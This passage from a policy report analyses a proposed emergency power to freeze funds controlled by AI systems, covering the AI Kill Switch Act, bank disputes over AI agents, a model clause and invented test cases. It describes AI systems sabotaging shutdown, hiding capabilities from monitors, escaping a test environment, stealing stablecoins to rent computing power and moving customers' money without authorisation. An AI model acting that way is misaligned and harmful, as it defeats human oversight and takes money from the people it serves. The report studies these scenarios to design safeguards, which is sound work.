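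Many of those affected, including foreign banks, foreign judges and most of the immigrants whose addresses ICE wanted, also can't vote for the legislators who set the rules. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, reply that democratic failure is no more likely in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct it during an emergency. They also doubt that courts should give foreigners special protection during emergencies. But even if they are right about how often democracy fails, these foreigners can't vote in normal times either.

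Other expansions took effect without a separate vote by legislators. FinCEN created bulk access administratively, the State Department listed the cartels, and Canada's cabinet made the crowdfunding rules permanent. Legislators had delegated broad powers to all three, so these decisions had some democratic basis, but a much weaker one than a vote on the new use itself would have provided.

Posner and Vermeule's case for judicial deference also fits some recent rulings poorly. According to SCOTUSblog, Roberts suggested in the tariff case that courts should be sceptical when alleged emergencies are used to justify intruding on Congress's powers, though that part of his opinion lacked a majority. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the Canadian appeal ruling a "notable exception" to a wider drift towards rule by emergency. Both courts ruled months or years after the measures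 began, so even these less deferential judges gave little immediate relief.

### What seven chosen cases cannot show

The seven laws are well known largely because people fought over them, so they probably make purpose limits look weaker than they are. A limit that works seldom leads to a lawsuit or news coverage. For example, the government lawyers' 1982 advice against releasing addresses for draft enforcement became important in court only because, more than 40 years later, another administration wanted addresses. Many similar refusals may exist that nobody has had a reason to look up.

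Secrecy biases the evidence the other way, because a misuse that leaves no public trace looks the same in the table as a limit that held. Auditors have not reported on what most Bank Secrecy Act users search for, and outsiders can't test the US government's assurance about payment data.

We also can't observe what officials would have done without a purpose clause. Treasury analysts may avoid searching the payment data for ordinary crimes because the agreement forbids it, or they may never have wanted to. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is ICE's access to bank reports and tax records. ICE could already read the bank reports, but it had to meet detailed conditions to get addresses from tax records, and it faced court orders when the IRS ignored those conditions. The limits weren't the only difference, though, because tax records also had a long history of strict confidentiality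 and well-organised groups were ready to sue.

The seven cases are also not fully independent of one another. The September 11 attacks shaped at least four of them, and the United States is involved in five. If the same political conditions weakened several limits at once, counting each law as a separate test would overstate the evidence. Two rows could also change soon, because the Canadian government's appeal is pending and the litigation over the tax addresses is unfinished.

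## What the record implies for an emergency power to freeze AI-controlled funds

No US law or bill in Congress appears to let the government freeze money because an AI system controls it. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill that would let the government shut down AI services but does not cover money. The government could use existing laws to freeze much of what an escaped AI system might hold, so a new power would mainly let it act faster. The history of the seven older laws suggests that officials would also use the new power for other purposes, unless the statute defines exactly which funds qualify and lets an outsider block a freeze.

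### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The sponsor's draft of 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year by rule, so the bill's reach could change without a vote in Congress.

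The Secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
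- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last trigger is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that gets hold of its own model weights (the numbers that make it work), but it sets no minimum level of harm. A sales chatbot that kept steering customers to the wrong product might technically qualify.

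An order could require the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Anadolu Agency reported that officials could start with mild steps, such as reducing computing power, before suspending a system. The text allows but does not require this gradual approach. The graduated steps appear in the part about what companies must be able to do, and the Secretary only has to consider them when writing the rules. An emergency order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

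The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives users no such right, even if an order cuts them off. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress but would not need its approval, and the orders would have no expiry date.

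The "accounts" in the bill are accounts with an AI service, not bank accounts. Officials could make an AI company disconnect an agent that was making payments, but they could not use the bill to freeze the money. The bill's list of actions also includes suspending an account that poses a risk of "a violation of law", so after a genuine incident officials might try to cut off someone they suspected of an unrelated offence. The bill exempts information companies submit from freedom of information laws, but does not limit how the department may use that information.

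The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he and Moran would have to reintroduce it, though by then House Democrats will have the majority and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post.

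### Powers that could already freeze the money

The Treasury could use the emergency economic powers act to freeze the funds if a foreigner had an interest in them and the president had declared a relevant emergency. It could not use the act to freeze purely American money, and after the *Van Loon* ruling it probably could not use it against a program that nobody can own or control. Judges can also issue seizure warrants for the proceeds of crime. That would often be enough when an AI agent has taken someone's money, although prosecutors might have trouble saying who committed the crime if no person intended the theft.

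A newer law covers stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Under the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), a company may issue them in the United States only if it can carry out any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, destroy or stop the transfer of its tokens, and does so. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoins to Americans unless that company can and will do the same. An order must meet three conditions:

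1. It comes from a court, or from a federal agency acting within its statutory powers.
2. It identifies the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity".
3. The law provides for a court or agency to review it.

The act requires issuers to build the technical means to freeze funds, which work equally well for any purpose. It does not give anyone a new reason to freeze. An official still needs another law that authorises the order, and the Treasury's existing blocking powers are unchanged. But if Congress later passed an emergency power to freeze AI-controlled funds, issuers could carry out the first order the same day.

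These duties are not yet in force. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which will supervise many of the issuers, finished its main rule in October 2026. The sanctions and money-laundering rules from FinCEN and OFAC were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

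The proposed rules would make issuers obey orders about tokens that have changed hands since the issuer sold them. FinCEN and OFAC expect most freezes to concern economic sanctions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). The duties to check customers and report suspicious activity would cover only the issuer's own dealings with customers, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). An issuer could therefore have to freeze the tokens of someone it knows nothing about, and would be unable to warn the government of a mistaken identity.

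### The dispute over AI agents in bank accounts

Banks began to deal with AI agents in customers' accounts in autumn 2026, after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September. JPMorgan Chase said on 13 October that it would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents". Citigroup and Bank of America announced restrictions the same week. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

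There is little public evidence so far that agents have escaped their owners' control. Axios reported that some had tried to do things customers had not asked for, and some had contacted call centres. But neither Axios nor Reuters found a confirmed loss, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which summarises both reports, adds that some customers had given the agents their passwords. A banking source told Reuters that such access cannot automatically be called unauthorised.

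The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a current account that pays about 0.1 percent to one that pays at least 3.3 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 percent on them would cost $47 billion a year, according to estimates in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). If the government relied on banks to identify agents that were out of control, it would be relying on firms that lose money when an agent finds a customer a better rate.

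Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 similarly treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Banks want these terms so that they don't have to pay for an agent's mistakes, but the terms would also complicate an emergency freeze, because the customer would count as having authorised even a transfer that the agent made against the customer's instructions.

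Officials have not settled who should be liable when a rogue AI agent makes an unauthorised transfer. Senator Ruben Gallego put the question to Rebekah Jurata, a Treasury nominee, who declined to take a position. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. Neither proposed a new freezing power. Banks can already disconnect most agents under their own terms, without an order, which weakens the case for an emergency power over ordinary bank accounts.

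### Pressures on the purpose of this power

An AI system can't legally own a bank account, so the money it controls will usually be in the name of a person or a company. That person may be a victim, an accomplice or someone who trusted an AI assistant too much. In each case, a freeze blocks the person's rent payments and access to wages, while the AI system loses only its use of the account. The Canadian order of 2022 caused the same problem for people who shared an account with a protester.

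Control by an AI system is also hard to prove quickly. The Financial Data Exchange (2026), which sets technical standards for sharing bank data, describes a company that replaces its software scripts with an AI agent that uses the same credentials, so the caller "looks identical" to the bank. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer and leaves no separate record of what it did. Even when a bank knows an agent is present, it may struggle to tell whether the agent is following instructions, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. A law that requires proof of AI control within an hour may therefore lead to guesses. In 2022, Canadian police acted on a "bare belief" when they faced the simpler question of whether a person was taking part in a protest.

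Ordinary criminals use the same tools. Qasim writes in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas website, that AI makes impersonation faster, cheaper and more convincing. Banks also worry about fraud rings that use agents to make purchases and claim refunds in large numbers. As more fraud involves an agent at some stage, a power over "AI-controlled funds" would cover more ordinary police work each year, even with the same wording. Inflation widened the reach of the $10,000 reporting threshold in a similar way.

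If nobody has reported an escaped agent, officials looking for AI-controlled funds would have to search the payments of millions of people for unusual patterns. Because that search starts without a suspect, the law couldn't simply copy the EU-US agreement's ban on data mining. A central database built for the purpose would also be useful to tax inspectors, immigration officers and detectives, who would probably ask for access. In the GENIUS Act, Congress has already told FinCEN to facilitate "novel methods" of detecting illicit activity in digital assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026).

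### A model clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration. No legislator has proposed it, and its time limits are guesses that a drafter would need to test with banks and courts.

1. The Treasury may order a financial institution to freeze funds only if, after proper inquiry, it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is moving them and that no person is directing the system or able to stop it. The order must identify each account or wallet and set out the evidence. A contract that treats an agent's acts as the customer's does not prove that a person is in control.
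2. An independent reviewer must approve the order before it takes effect. A court appoints the reviewer, who must already have security clearance. If the reviewer does not answer within one hour, the order takes effect but ends after 24 hours unless the reviewer has approved it by then.
3. Nobody may use the order, or information that anyone gains through it, except to stop the system from spending the funds and to return them to their lawful owner. This rule binds every later recipient. A judge may allow another use by issuing a warrant that names a person and a crime. Institutions search their own records for qualifying funds and may report only the accounts they find.
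4. The Treasury must notify everyone known to have a claim to the funds within 24 hours. If one of them objects, a court must rule within three days, and the Treasury must prove that the funds qualify. Until the court rules, the lawful owner may withdraw money for living costs, wages and legal fees.
5. The order ends when the Treasury learns that the funds do not qualify, when their lawful owner regains control of them, or after seven days, whichever comes first. A court may extend it on fresh evidence, but not beyond 90 days in total. Everyone who received information under the order must delete it within 30 days of the end, except what a warrant or a pending case covers. The reviewer checks the deletion.
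6. If the funds did not qualify, the government must compensate the lawful owner for any loss, even if officials acted in good faith.

The most important choice is the test in paragraph 1, which depends on whether a person can stop the system and not on danger to the economy or national security. A company can show that a person has control with evidence such as a log of who switched an agent off, while almost any unwelcome transaction could be called a danger to the economy. The one-hour rule in paragraph 2 is a compromise that lets the Treasury make an urgent freeze when the reviewer is asleep or overwhelmed, but only for a day if the reviewer doesn't respond.

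### Three invented cases

In the first case, an agent escapes from a software company's test environment, steals $2 million in stablecoins and starts renting computers with the money. The company tells the Treasury that it can't stop the agent and gives the wallet's address. The clause works well here because the reviewer can compare the company's statement with the order in a few minutes, and the issuer can freeze the tokens. The victims of the theft can then ask a court for their money.

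But the clause depends heavily on the company's honesty. A company that has lost control of an agent may face lawsuits and falling sales, so it has reasons to delay reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it 15 days to report, which is far too long for a freeze. The 90-day limit is another weakness. If the agent is still active when the order expires and no victim has come forward, the issuer would have to unfreeze the agent's wallet. To prevent this, the Treasury would need to use the 90 days to persuade a court to take custody of the money under ordinary property law, and a better draft might provide for that.

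In the second case, 12 people run a fraud ring that uses AI agents to imitate bank customers and empty their accounts. Detectives want an emergency order because it is faster than a seizure warrant. The funds don't qualify, since the ring directs the agents and can switch them off. If the detectives' file names the people involved, the reviewer should refuse the order. The detectives would then have to go to a judge, as they do now.

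At the start of an investigation, the file may contain no names, only rapid payments that seem to come from software. An escaped agent's payments might look the same. The Treasury could then get an order in good faith, discover the ring behind the payments three days later, and have to end the freeze. Before ending it, the Treasury could ask a judge for a warrant, which would keep the money in place and let detectives use the information.

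This gives officials a reason not to look hard for the humans, because finding one ends the emergency order. The words "after proper inquiry" are supposed to prevent that, but a reviewer with one hour to decide will have trouble judging how hard officials looked. If fraud cases arrived every day, the reviewer might also start approving orders out of habit. Publishing the number of orders refused, as the European Commission did for searches of payment data, would at least help outsiders notice if that happened.

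The last case involves a lawful investment firm whose AI system sells large amounts of government bonds during a budget dispute. Ministers call the system a threat to the economy. The firm's staff set the system's limits, watch its trades and can switch it off. If the firm were foreign, a claim of economic harm might justify freezing its money under a law like Britain's 2001 act. The claim is irrelevant under the model clause, and the reviewer should block the order before it takes effect.

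A determined official could still misuse the power. The system makes thousands of trades a minute, so the official might argue that nobody really directs it and that the off switch is a formality. The firm could disprove this by switching the system off for an hour, but that would stop the trades, which may be what the official wanted. If the reviewer failed to answer in time, the firm could lose access to its money for a day. A firm that trades with borrowed money might not survive that, and compensation a year later would go to its creditors.

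The clause also restricts only the power it creates. If some of the firm's investors were foreign, the president could declare an emergency over foreign manipulation of the bond market and try to freeze their holdings under the older act. Ministers could also ask the legislature to change paragraph 1 so that a threat to the economy was enough. The clause would force them to seek that change openly, but a legislature can later remove a safeguard, as the British terrorist-financing freezes showed.

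### Speed against restriction

In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that lawmakers should set strict limits on emergency powers before an AI emergency happens. Its article mainly discusses state governors. State emergency laws often cover any "man-made" disaster and let governors suspend regulations or take over private property. The article proposes an objective trigger, possibly a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers a governor may use in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping.

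The article supports this with examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato thinks the debate was more partisan than it needed to be because these limits came after governors had already used the powers. That is a good argument for legislating early, while nobody knows which party's supporters would be targeted in an AI emergency.

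The opposite worry is that a narrow law will fail in an emergency its drafters did not imagine. The AI Kill Switch Act may be an example. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the bill, but it began during an OpenAI test, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. Anadolu Agency observed that the incident might not have triggered the bill's emergency powers. A government lawyer could reply that a test stops being "structured" once the system leaves the test environment, but would have to win that argument while the system was still running. If legislators can fail to cover the event that prompted a bill, they will probably do worse with events that have not happened yet.

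Gallego also asked the Treasury nominee what should happen if AI agents that customers had told to watch for risk suddenly caused a run on the banks. Each agent would be doing what its owner wanted, and each owner could stop it, so none of the funds would qualify under the model clause, even though the run could bring down a bank within hours. It is hard to write a definition that covers this case and still protects the bond-trading firm, because both involve lawful owners whose AI systems do something that frightens the government.

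In the bank run, the banks themselves could disconnect the agents, as several have already done for other reasons, without freezing anyone's savings. If that was not enough, the government could ask Congress to pass a specific law, as it did within days in the banking crisis of 1933. But by then President Roosevelt had already closed the banks under a wartime act. A narrow statute may similarly lead a president to stretch another power with fewer safeguards.

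Cato answers the objection about speed briefly, writing that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding "in the first hours of a genuine crisis". This is true of the expiry date and the vote in the legislature, which come later. It is less convincing for the trigger, because independent experts would need time to examine an AI system before making a finding, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime.

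How much delay is acceptable depends on what an escaped agent could do with the money. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argued for having a shutdown power ready before a disaster. People who share Lieu's fears would say that stopping an agent from buying more computing power justifies wrongly freezing a few accounts. That may be right for a single freeze, but the same argument could be used to justify any number of them. If a government is wrong about most of its emergencies, it will freeze many innocent people's money for each real agent it catches.

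The trade-off is also less severe for the freeze than for the bank records behind it, because a court can return frozen money but can't undo a disclosure. Legislators who want more speed could therefore accept weaker evidence for the first 24 hours of a freeze and still apply the limits on data from the start. An escaped agent can spend the money while officials wait for approval to freeze it, but officials lose little by needing a warrant before they share bank records with another agency.
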